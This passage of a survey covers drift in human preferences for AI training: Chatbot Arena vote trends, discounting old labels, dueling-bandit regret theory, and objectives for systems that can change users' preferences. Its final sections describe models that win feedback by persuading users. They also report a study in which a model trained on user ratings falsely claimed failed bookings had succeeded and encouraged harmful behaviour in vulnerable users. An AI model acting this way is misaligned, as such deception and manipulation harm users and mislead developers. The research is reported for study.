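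In a much larger study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They included only pairs of models whose versions were fixed, so changes to the models could not explain any change in the votes. Voters didn't know which models they were comparing, and they could choose either answer, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad.

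For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time throughout 2024. That proportion moved by at most 1.9 points in either direction from January to August, a period in which "both are bad" became about 14 points more common.

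The researchers tested several other explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Monthly rise in "both are bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Different voters | Same voter, compared over at least a month | 1.90 points |
| Different voters and pairs | Same voter judging the same pair of models again | 2.30 points |
| Harder prompts | Easy, single-turn English prompts only | 1.30 points |
| Changes in how companies ran the models | Only models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 points |
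| Changes to the website | Trend measured only between changes to the page | 1.03 to 2.61 points |

None of them removed the rise. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu conclude that standards rose as the available models improved. A typical model on the site in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole site was almost the same at the two dates (20.6% and 19.4%). The models may have raised people's standards, but the votes don't show what else each person had used, or whether people demanded more or had become better at spotting errors.

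This is close to the case in which both responses lose value and the margin between them stays the same. A dataset of winners and losers from 2024 would show no trend, even though people were rejecting both answers far more often. For the same reason, a model of relative preferences trained on that data would have stayed accurate. The change can still affect the margins if the developer counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side. Suppose the better model always wins two thirds of the decisive votes and there are no ties. If "both are bad" rises from 15% of votes to 25%, the fitted margin shrinks from 0.58 to 0.51, although nobody's preference between the two has changed.

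The votes do not rule out preference drift. The prompts and answers differed from vote to vote, so the study compares models rather than fixed pairs of responses. Changes in opposite directions could also cancel in the average. The stronger model's share fell by up to 9.4 points during 2023, though that figure comes from relatively few votes about a small set of early models. The voter identifiers come from network addresses, which several people may share.

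Labels can shift even when the same people label the same items. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators identified techniques of social influence in texts, and labelled some of the texts both before and after the main project. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It was higher for experts (0.51) than for others (0.39). Some of the change may be improvement, since people who get better at a task should revise some of their first answers. Discounting old labels would help a developer in that case too, but because the annotators had learned something rather than because their opinions had changed.

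Together, these studies give stronger evidence that people's standards rise than that people change which response they prefer. A developer who has collected judgments of chatbot answers over a year or two has good reason to record the dates of any absolute labels and recheck them. There is less reason to discount comparisons of the same age, and it comes from topics where opinion is known to have changed.

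### Windows, retraining and memory

Discounting is one of several ways to handle old judgments. Another is a *sliding window*, which gives full weight to every judgment within a certain age and discards the rest. If each time step has the same number of judgments, a discount factor of 0.95 and a window of 39 steps have the same effective sample size and the same average judgment age. However, 39 steps after a sudden change in preferences, the window contains no outdated judgments, while the discounted dataset still has 13.5% of its weight on them. The window's drawback is that it gives a judgment from 38 steps ago the same weight as one from today.

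In Son and colleagues' artificial environment, a window of 33 steps, which exactly covered the final stable period, matched NS-DPO's accuracy, but only after more training steps. A window of 10 reached about the same accuracy even more slowly, and windows larger than 33 did worse because they included older, conflicting judgments. The researchers conclude that the discount factor is easier to choose than the window length, at least in this set-up.

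Neither method depends on what a judgment is about. A three-year-old preference for a refusal over instructions for making a weapon gets the same weight as a three-year-old preference for a fashionable turn of phrase. A developer who discards both may lose an unchanged preference that few recent judgments test. Researchers in continual learning, which trains a model on a sequence of tasks or datasets, worry mainly about this danger. They call it *catastrophic forgetting*, a sharp drop in performance on earlier tasks after training on new ones. *COPR* (2024) applies this concern to preferences by training a model on new ones under constraints that preserve the old ones, because forgetting old preferences can make the model's responses unhelpful or harmful.

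*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys three families of methods for continual learning. Replay mixes stored examples from earlier datasets into the new training data. Regularisation penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. Modular methods freeze the existing weights and put new learning into added weights. All three help when a developer wants to add to the preferences already learned, but they can do harm when new preferences contradict old ones. For example, replaying the 1,000 old judgments of A and B alongside the 250 new ones would bring back the pooled margin of +0.85. The survey therefore says that continual alignment has to reweight competing preferences rather than treat everything learned earlier as equally reusable.

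Retraining from the reference policy on recent judgments avoids both problems if there are enough recent judgments. This repeats only the preference stage, which takes much less computation than repeating a large model's pretraining, the kind of retraining the survey calls impractical for frequent updates. The main obstacle is therefore often the supply of fresh judgments. In the example of A and B, retraining on the 250 recent judgments would give the right margin, with a standard error of 2.9 percentage points in A's share. In a dataset with only one judgment per pair, using only the recent judgments would discard four fifths of the pairs.

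Developers can also take feedback from ordinary use. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on users' follow-up messages, without comparisons or ratings. If a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence and complains, the method computes the probability of each token in the original answer with and without the complaint in the prompt. Training then makes tokens more likely if the complaint raised their probability and less likely if it lowered it. After training on 14,000 real conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2, with no loss on the other benchmarks tested. The researchers also report that the method adapts a model to individual users over time, but they tested this on simulated users. Each update changes the model's weights, so if a preference turns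 out to be outdated, there is no separate entry to delete.

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores each user's preferences as explicit notes. Before acting, the agent looks up the relevant notes, and if the request is ambiguous and it finds none, it asks a question. After acting, it revises the notes if the user corrects it. In one example, the agent learns that a user's favourite drink is Coke, then that she prefers tea when she is sleepy, and later that she has switched from tea to coffee. The notes can record that the preference for tea applies only when she is sleepy and that coffee has since replaced tea, whereas giving older comparisons less weight doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

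Asking questions in advance doesn't solve the problem of drift, because an agent with an outdated note has no reason to ask. Liang and colleagues prove that an agent that never learns from corrections after acting makes a number of errors proportional to the number of requests, even if preferences change only once. An agent that updates its notes correctly after the first error following each change makes at most one error per change, as long as no request is ambiguous. If a share $a$ of $T$ requests is ambiguous and the agent may ask $k$ questions about each, with $m$ equally informative answers to choose from, the expected number of errors is of order

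$$
K+a\,T\,m^{-k}
$$

where $K$ is the number of changes. With 1,000 requests, a fifth of them ambiguous, and three questions with four possible answers each, the second term is only about 3.

The guarantee depends heavily on the kind of feedback the agent gets. When a user says "Actually, I like Sprite most now", she names her new favourite, and the theorem assumes that the agent then gets the preference right. A comparison would show only that she preferred Sprite to Coke on this occasion, and the agent would need further judgments to learn whether she had changed her mind or made an exception. In the two benchmarks that Liang and colleagues built, one with household robots and one with online shopping, the agent adapted faster to changed preferences than versions with no memory or with only one kind of feedback. Notes like these suit preferences that a person can put into a sentence, but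 many of the preferences that developers collect as comparisons, such as which of two poems is better, are hard to state.

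## When a learner can track changing preferences from comparisons alone

Learning theorists have studied how well a learner can follow changing preferences from comparisons alone, usually in a repeated game called the *dueling bandit*. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among the same options and sees only the results of its own choices. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two of $K$ options in each of $T$ rounds and sees which one wins. In a typical use, a search engine company can merge the results of two ranking methods into one list and count which method's results get more clicks (Suk and Agarwal, 2023, *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*).

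Let $P_t(i,j)$ be the probability that option $i$ beats option $j$ in round $t$, and let the *gap* be $\delta_t(i,j)=P_t(i,j)-\tfrac12$. A *Condorcet winner*, written $a_t^*$, is an option that no other option beats more than half the time. Most of the theory assumes that every round has one, which rules out a cycle of majorities among the top options. The *shortfall* of option $a$, written $\rho_t(a)=\delta_t(a_t^*,a)$, is the winner's gap over it in that round. *Dynamic regret* averages the shortfalls of the learner's two picks, $i_t$ and $j_t$, and adds up these averages over all rounds:

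$$
\mathrm{DR}(T)=\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\rho_t(i_t)+\rho_t(j_t)\big]
$$

A learner that compares the current winner with itself has no regret in that round, but it also learns nothing, because either copy is equally likely to win whatever the preferences are. To find out whether preferences have changed, it has to compare different options and risk picking a worse one.

Static regret, the older measure, compares the learner with the best single option over the whole period. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, show why this measure is too lenient. Suppose A always beats B in the first half of $T$ rounds and always loses in the second half. A learner that picks A as both options in every round has no static regret, since neither A nor B is better over the whole period. Its dynamic regret is $T/4$, because it incurs a regret of $1/2$ in each of the $T/2$ rounds of the second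 half.

### When the amount of change is limited

No learner can keep up with unlimited change. If a coin toss decides in each round whether A is certain to beat B or certain to lose to it, the expected dynamic regret over $T$ rounds is $T/4$ whatever the learner does. A useful guarantee therefore has to depend on how much preferences change.

*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) uses two competing players, each of which chooses one of the two options to be compared. Each player keeps a weight for every option, mostly draws options in proportion to their weights, and raises the weight of an option that wins. After every round, each option receives a small share of the total weight, so an option that has lost for a long time can recover quickly if people come to like it.

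If the best option changes $S$ times and the learner is given $S$ in advance, the dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The changes divide the period into about $S$ stretches of $T/S$ rounds, and finding the best option again adds regret of about $\sqrt{KT/S}$ in each stretch, for a total of about $\sqrt{SKT}$. For gradual change, Saha and Gupta define $V$ as the sum of the largest changes in any win probability from each round to the next. If the learner is given $V$, the regret is of order $V^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. They prove that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors.

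A developer rarely knows how often preferences will change, and without that knowledge Saha and Gupta's guarantee weakens to $S\sqrt{KT}$. Kleine Buening and Saha gave the first algorithm that adapts to an unknown number of changes. It drops an option once another has beaten it by more than chance would explain. Since a dropped option may later become the best, the algorithm retries dropped options at random times and for random durations. Short trials are enough to detect large changes, but small changes need longer trials, which the algorithm runs less often. When it has dropped every option, it starts again. Its regret is of order $K\sqrt{ST}$, where $S$ counts only changes of the Condorcet winner. This is worse than $\sqrt{SKT}$ by a factor of $\sqrt K$, because the algorithm estimates the win rate of every pair of options.

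### Which changes are significant

Even a change of winner may not matter. If A and B are almost equally good, they can swap places every day and a learner that stays with A loses very little. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, proposed counting only the changes that leave no safe option, and Kleine Buening and Saha adapted the idea to comparisons. Option $a$ has *significant regret* between rounds $u$ and $v$ if its shortfalls over that interval add up to a threshold:

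$$
\sum_{t=u}^{v}\rho_t(a)\;\ge\;\sqrt{K(v-u)}
$$

The right-hand side is roughly the regret a learner would incur anyway by exploring over that interval. A *significant shift* occurs once every option has had significant regret on some interval since the last shift. With three options and a gap of 0.1, an inferior option's regret reaches the threshold after about 300 rounds, since $0.1\times300=\sqrt{3\times300}$. With a gap of 0.01, it takes about 30,000 rounds. A new favourite that leads by 0.1 but loses its lead after 100 rounds does not cause a significant shift.

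Let $\tilde L$ be the number of significant shifts, which never exceeds the number of times the winner changes. Ideally, a learner that doesn't know $\tilde L$ would have regret of order $\sqrt{\tilde L KT}$. Suk and Kpotufe achieved this for numerical rewards, up to logarithmic factors, but Suk and Agarwal proved that it is impossible in general for comparisons.

### The impossibility proof

Their proof uses three options, A, B and C, and two tables of win probabilities. Each entry is the probability that the option in that row beats the option in that column, with both in the order A, B, C:

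$$
P^+=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12+\epsilon&1\\[2pt]\tfrac12-\epsilon&\tfrac12&\tfrac12+\epsilon\\[2pt]0&\tfrac12-\epsilon&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},
\qquad
P^-=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12-\epsilon&0\\[2pt]\tfrac12+\epsilon&\tfrac12&\tfrac12-\epsilon\\[2pt]1&\tfrac12+\epsilon&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}
$$

Here $\epsilon$ is smaller than $1/\sqrt T$. Under $P^+$, A is the Condorcet winner, and it always beats C but barely beats B. Under $P^-$, A and C swap roles. In each round, a fair coin toss decides which table applies, and the learner never sees the result.

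1. No significant shift occurs. B trails the current winner by only $\epsilon$ in every round, so over any $n$ rounds its regret is $n\epsilon<\sqrt n$, which is below the threshold. B is a safe option from beginning to end.
2. Every comparison looks like a fair coin toss. A beats C with probability 1 or 0, which averages to one half. The other two pairs have probabilities of $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ and $\tfrac12-\epsilon$, which also average to one half. The comparisons therefore contain no information about which option is safe.
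3. A and C are expensive to pick. Each trails the winner by $\tfrac12$ in half of the rounds, so its average gap is $\tfrac14$. Dynamic regret averages over the two picks in a round, so each pick of A or C adds $\tfrac18$ to the expected total.
4. The learner makes $2T$ picks. If at least $T$ of them, on average, are A or C, the expected regret is at least $T/8$.
5. Otherwise, the learner picks B more than $T$ times on average. Now swap B and C in both tables, so that C is the safe option. The comparisons still look like fair coin tosses, so the learner behaves as before and still picks B more than $T$ times. But each of those picks now adds $\tfrac18$, so the regret exceeds $T/8$.

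Any given learner therefore fails in one of the two arrangements. Its regret there is at least 125,000 over a million rounds, whereas $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 1,700. Averaging over all three possible safe options raises the bound to $T/6$, which is about the regret from picking at random.

This doesn't contradict the earlier guarantees, which depend on the number of all changes or of changes of winner. Here the winner changes in about half of the rounds, so those guarantees allow regret proportional to $T$. The result shows only that the learner can't exploit the safe option. On average, the learner loses nothing against a fixed option, since all three are equally good over the whole period.

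### Why numerical rewards avoid the problem

Suppose instead that the learner sees a numerical reward for each option it picks. Let $\mu_t(a)$ be option $a$'s average reward in round $t$, $\mu_t^*$ the reward of the best option, and $b$ a safe option. Then

$$
\mu_t^*-\mu_t(a)=\big[\mu_t^*-\mu_t(b)\big]+\big[\mu_t(b)-\mu_t(a)\big]
$$

The first bracket has a small total over time because $b$ is safe. The second compares two fixed options, and a learner can estimate its total even if the best option changes in every round. An option that does badly against the changing best option must also do badly against $b$, so the learner can find and drop it.

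For example, suppose a coin toss in each round decides whether A gives a reward of 1 and C gives 0, or the reverse, while B always gives $1-\epsilon$. B is again within $\epsilon$ of the best option in every round. But the average reward is now 0.5 for A and C and almost 1 for B, so the learner soon settles on B.

Kleine Buening and Saha point out that gaps between win probabilities need not add up in this way. Under $P^+$, A's gap over B and B's gap over C total $2\epsilon$, while A's gap over C is $\tfrac12$. B nearly ties with both A, the winner, and C, the loser, so comparing options with B doesn't reveal which ones are bad.

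### Two conditions that restore tracking

Two conditions on win probabilities rule this out. Suppose that the options have an order in each round, which may change between rounds, and that $i$ ranks at least as high as $j$ and $j$ at least as high as $k$.

- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires $\delta_t(i,k)\ge\max\{\delta_t(i,j),\delta_t(j,k)\}$. The gap between the two outer options must be at least as large as either of the gaps in between.
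- The *stochastic triangle inequality* requires $\delta_t(i,k)\le\delta_t(i,j)+\delta_t(j,k)$. The outer gap must be no larger than the other two combined.

Together they imply a substitute for the identity that holds for rewards. For any options $b$ and $c$,

$$
\delta_t(a_t^*,c)\le 2\,\delta_t(a_t^*,b)+\delta_t(b,c)
$$

If $b$ ranks above $c$, this follows from the triangle inequality. If $c$ ranks above $b$, strong transitivity gives $\delta_t(a_t^*,c)\le\delta_t(a_t^*,b)$ and $\delta_t(c,b)\le\delta_t(a_t^*,b)$. The second inequality means that $\delta_t(a_t^*,b)+\delta_t(b,c)$ is at least zero, so adding this sum to the right side of the first inequality keeps it true. Therefore, when $b$ is safe, an option that does badly against the current winner also does badly against $b$.

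The tables in the proof satisfy strong transitivity but violate the triangle inequality. Suk and Agarwal give a second pair that satisfies the triangle inequality but violates strong transitivity, which shows that neither condition is enough without the other. In this pair, A loses to both B and C by $\epsilon$, and a coin toss in each round decides whether B always beats C or C always beats B. A is safe, but again every comparison looks like a fair coin toss.

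With both conditions, Suk and Agarwal's own algorithm has regret of at most a constant times

$$
\log^3(T)\,\sqrt{K(\tilde L+1)T}
$$

without knowing $\tilde L$. The algorithm keeps one candidate option in every comparison and draws the opponent at random from the options still in contention. It replaces the candidate when some other option would have beaten the whole sequence of candidates so far by a clear margin. Comparing every option with one candidate, and not with every other option, removes the extra factor of $\sqrt K$.

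The table gives the size of each rate for 10 options, a million rounds and 100 changes of winner, of which 5 are significant. It omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Result | Conditions beyond a Condorcet winner | Amount of change known | Rate | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gupta | None | Yes | $\sqrt{SKT}$ | 31,600 |
| Saha and Gupta | None | No | $S\sqrt{KT}$ | 316,000 |
| Kleine Buening and Saha | None | No | $K\sqrt{ST}$ | 100,000 |
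| Kleine Buening and Saha | Both | No | $K\sqrt{\tilde LT}$ | 22,400 |
| Suk and Agarwal | Both | No | $\sqrt{\tilde LKT}$ | 7,100 |

The factors left out are large. With three options, no significant shift and a constant of 1, the last bound drops below $T/2$, the most regret a learner can have, only after about a billion rounds. In practice the algorithm does much better than its bound. Suk and Agarwal simulated 10 options over 50,000 rounds, with each option beating the next one down in two thirds of comparisons. When they reshuffled the order four times, their algorithm's average regret was 3,346, compared with 5,331 for Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, 14,142 for an older algorithm designed for fixed preferences, and 18,684 for random picks. But being ready for change adds substantial regret when preferences stay fixed. In that case, the older algorithm's regret was only 140, against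 3,048 for Suk and Agarwal's.

### Bradley-Terry preferences meet both conditions

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap depends only on the margin $m$ between two scores, through the function $g(m)=\sigma(m)-\tfrac12=\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$. Let A, B and C be three options, ordered from highest to lowest score. If A's margin over B is $x\ge0$ and B's margin over C is $y\ge0$, then A's margin over C is $x+y$.

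Since $g$ is increasing, $g(x+y)$ is at least as large as both $g(x)$ and $g(y)$, which is strong transitivity. The addition formula for the hyperbolic tangent gives

$$
g(x+y)=\frac{g(x)+g(y)}{1+4\,g(x)\,g(y)}\;\le\;g(x)+g(y)
$$

because the denominator is at least 1. This is the triangle inequality. Two gaps of 0.25, for example, give an outer gap of $0.5/1.25=0.4$.

This argument holds even if the scores change in every round. The impossibility result therefore applies only when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a coin toss decides in each round whether A, B and C have scores of 4, 3.9 and 0 or of 0, 3.9 and 4. B is close to the best option in every round, as in the proof. But it beats the worse of the other two 98% of the time and the better one 47.5% of the time. Averaged over rounds, B wins about 73% of its comparisons with each of them, so the learner can now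 identify it as the safe option from the data.

If the win probability is an increasing, symmetric function of the margin, strong transitivity must hold but the triangle inequality may not, although Kleine Buening and Saha state that both do. For three options spaced one unit apart, if a margin of 1 produced a gap of 0.05 and a margin of 2 a gap of 0.4, the gap between the first and last options would be four times the sum of the other two gaps. The inequality holds if the win-probability curve flattens as the margin grows, as the logistic curve and Thurstone's normal curve do.

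Preferences can also meet both conditions without following the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the two conditions allow A to beat C from 75% to 100% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, strong transitivity fails.

A small departure from Bradley-Terry causes only limited regret in the proof's construction. If whichever of A and C is stronger wins 55% of the time instead of always, the same argument gives a regret of at least $T/80$ instead of $T/8$. The tests on Chatbot Arena votes found only a small misfit with Bradley-Terry, though they concerned whole models and not individual responses.

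### Weaker goals

Instead of the Condorcet winner, a learner can track the *Borda winner*, the option most likely to beat a randomly chosen option. This always exists, even if preferences form a cycle. Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, give an algorithm that requires no condition on preferences and no knowledge of how much they change. Its regret is of order $\tilde L_B^{1/3}K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where $\tilde L_B$ counts significant shifts defined by Borda scores. Suk and Agarwal prove that this is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. The regret grows faster with $T$ than the $\sqrt T$ rate for Condorcet winners. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

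This doesn't help the learner in the impossibility proof. B's average win rate is about one half under both tables, while the current winner's is about two thirds, so B is not safe by the Borda measure and reaches the new threshold after about 650 rounds. Significant shifts then keep occurring, and the guarantee again allows regret proportional to $T$.

The same paper shows that a learner can track Condorcet winners under a weaker condition. The winner must do at least as well against each opponent as any other option does, but the remaining options can form cycles. The regret is of order $S_{\text{approx}}^{1/3}K^{2/3}T^{2/3}$, where $S_{\text{approx}}$ counts the times when no single option has stayed close to the winner in its results against every opponent. Both tables in the proof satisfy this condition, but B's results against the loser are so much worse than the winner's that B no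 longer counts as close after about 72 rounds. This guarantee therefore doesn't help there either.

### What carries over to language models

The closest match in language-model development is a company choosing among a few models or system prompts by showing users pairs of answers. It receives new comparisons continually and is harmed whenever it shows users a worse answer. Training a model on preferences differs in several ways.

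Every adaptive algorithm above relies on being able to compare a discarded response again, which a trainer with a stored dataset can't do. But analysing stored comparisons adds no regret, so the relevant measure is how good the final policy is. The NS-DPO bound addresses this, assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that there is a known limit on how much they change in total.

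The proof also assumes that preferences switch at random from one round to the next, whereas public opinion usually drifts. Let $V$ be the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change in any win probability. If $V$ is known and equals 0.4 over a million comparisons of 10 options, Saha and Gupta's regret bound is about 16,000, or 0.016 per round, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Their bound doesn't require transitivity or the triangle inequality.

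Random switching is more realistic when successive comparisons come from different people. A system might serve two groups of users in random order without being able to tell them apart. The preferences it observes then change from round to round, as in the proof, even if nobody changes their mind. If each group follows the Bradley-Terry model, the system can still use win rates to identify a response that both groups find nearly ideal. But a group's pooled preferences may break the two conditions if people within the group disagree. Asking users which group they belong to would remove the difficulty, since the system could then learn a separate answer for each group.

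The largest difference is the number of options. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible responses of just ten tokens. A regret bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ gives no useful guarantee once $K$ exceeds $T$, so a useful bound has to assume that similar responses have similar win probabilities. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) studies significant shifts with infinitely many options, and *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) studies comparisons in continuous spaces. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) studies options whose rewards are a linear function of their features, with weights that drift over time. Its bounds have the best possible dependence on the number of rounds and the amount of drift, up to logarithmic factors. But its learner sees numerical rewards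 and has to know a limit on the drift in advance.

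## When the system changes the preferences it learns from

The methods described so far for tracking changing preferences assume that the changes come from outside the system. Son and colleagues attribute drift to new information, social influence and changes in who answers the questions. In their model, the score of a response depends on the date but not on anything the policy has said. But a model that talks to people every day can also change their preferences, and then be trained on the changed preferences.

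Unlike the dates of judgments, a comparison group can separate these two causes. If people who never used the system changed their minds by the same amount, something other than the system probably caused the change.

### Two ways to win a later comparison

Suppose a user has a conversation with a model (step 1) and then chooses between the model's answer to a new question and a fixed rival answer (step 2). At first the user likes both answers equally, so the margin is zero and the model's answer wins half the time. The model can raise its win rate by writing a better answer, one that the user would prefer by a margin of 1 under their existing preferences. It can also keep the same answer and use step 1 to convince the user that a confident tone, which the answer already has, matters most. Suppose this also raises the margin to 1.

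| Step 1 | Step 2 | Wins among users who had the conversation | Wins among people who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Original answer | 50% | 50% |
| Ordinary conversation | Better answer | 73% | 73% |
| Persuasive conversation | Original answer | 73% | 50% |

The developer sees only the third column, where persuasion and improvement produce the same number of wins. If training credits the whole conversation for a win, it will reinforce persuasion as readily as a better answer. The last column shows the shift but not whether it was bad. The table would look the same if step 1 had taught the user about a dangerous drug interaction and the user then rightly preferred an answer that warned of it.

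A thumbs-up on a single answer has the same weakness. The thumbs-up rate can also rise because a conversation raises the user's opinion of every answer equally. That doesn't change the margin between two compared answers, unless they come from different conversations.

### Rewards that depend on the person's state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, adapt the Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in sequence. It consists of states $s$, actions $a$, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and a fixed reward function. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$ (in this section, $\theta$ describes the person and not the model's parameters). The cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates an outcome,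 such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the system's action can change both the world and the person:

$$
\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)
$$

A policy *influences* the person if the cognitive states follow a different distribution from the one they would follow if the system did nothing.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to normal when the system does nothing. Being shown a conspiracy theory scores −100 by Bob's original preferences and +100 by his changed ones. If the system shows him one at each of three steps, the total is −300 by his original preferences. If each step is scored by the preferences he has at that step, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and no other policy scores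 higher. Carroll and colleagues call this situation, in which no policy is best by both sets of preferences, *normative ambiguity*.

The mathematics can't resolve this ambiguity, because the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. For example, Bob could hate exercise until a coach persuades him to try it. Treating $\theta$ as part of the state doesn't help either, since someone still has to decide which $R_\theta$ to use to evaluate each step.

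### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that decision:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier objection to influence |
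| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Later changes of mind don't affect the total | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had by then without the system | Leaves room for people to change on their own | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, provided the system doesn't alter how preferences develop | Rules out influence | May allow little except inaction |
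| Myopic reward | Those at that step, with no regard for later steps | The system gains nothing from changing future preferences | Some influence pays off at once, and the system can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that someone has chosen as correct | Works well if the choice is right | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every set of preferences the person could come to have | Makes no version of the person worse off than inaction would | Often allows only inaction |

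Under initial reward, the system can still have a reason to influence people. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system will keep him one, and asking him again later won't help because he will repeat the same preference. The system can also lead people away from the preferences it is trying to satisfy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under initial reward, the system would make him a poet and keep him one, however unhappy he became.

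Maximizing real-time reward can lead a system to influence a person even when their original and changed preferences both rate inaction above influence. In one example, every option scores higher under the changed preferences (25 for inaction and 20 for influence), so the best policy influences the person at every step except the last to keep the scores high. This result assumes that scores from different times are on the same scale, which pairwise judgments can't establish.

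Shortening the period over which the system plans is only a partial remedy. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which the system can change the user's preferences once, irreversibly. They prove that if the average real-time reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, a system maximising that reward over a long enough period does better by causing the change. But planning over a short period favours clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust later.

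ParetoUD, one of two objectives that they propose themselves, combines Pareto efficiency with *unambiguous desirability*. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if it does at least as well as the inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ by every reward function the person could come to have:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for all }\theta
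$$

From these policies, the developer picks one that can't be improved for one $\theta$ without making it worse for another. Suppose someone can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and would consider staying undecided the worst outcome both now and after entering either career. The system is then allowed to encourage either career. In Bob's case, it is only allowed to do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. Developers therefore have to either build a system that acts only when the benefit is beyond dispute or make contested judgments about which influence is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it. Their examples are tiny, and they assume that the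 developer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. The examples are enough to prove that each objective can fail, but not to show how often it would.

The choice between comparisons and ratings doesn't determine which objective a developer is using. Carroll and colleagues match real-time reward to both ratings (a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply) and comparisons (a choice between two replies at every turn). A rating of a whole conversation at its end is closer to final reward. Ordinary RLHF resembles final reward if each token counts as a step, and myopic reward if each reply counts as one.

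### When the latest preference should count

Son and colleagues place their discounting method, NS-DPO, between two of these objectives. It resembles privileged reward because it treats present preferences as the most important. It also resembles initial reward, since future users will get a model that reflects preferences from before they used it. Prioritizing present preferences is reasonable when opinion has changed for reasons outside the system, because today's users are the ones who receive the answers.

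Discounting older judgments is harder to justify if the model caused the change in preferences. Those judgments may then be the only evidence of what people preferred before the model influenced them. With discounting, each round of training would move the model closer to preferences it had helped to create.

Even without manipulation, the latest preference doesn't always deserve priority. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. She made the first request anticipating the second, which is a reason to give the first more weight. But refusing now would override someone who may have changed her mind.

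Carroll and colleagues describe a disagreement among philosophers about such cases. Paul and Sunstein consider a nudge legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew objects that a manipulative nudge could produce that judgment, and suggests that the person should approve both before and after. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist passes Paul and Sunstein's test but fails Pettigrew's. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions. The drawback of the stricter test is that it also rules out changes that people resist at first but are later glad of.

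Pettigrew has also proposed weighing the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves against each other. Carroll and colleagues reply that if the person chooses new weights at each decision, the resulting plans may be inconsistent.

A developer has more reason to follow a person's later preference if the person has since learned something true, and less reason if the system that caused the change also benefits from it. Comparison data shows only which option the person chose, so here too the developer would need people's reasons as well as their choices.

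### Training on users' approval

A feedback loop forms only if training rewards a model for influencing people and the model's conversations change what people prefer. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of single conversations, with another language model playing the users. When a booking tool failed, the trained model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who would reward it for doing so. It still learned this when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, and it behaved appropriately with the rest.

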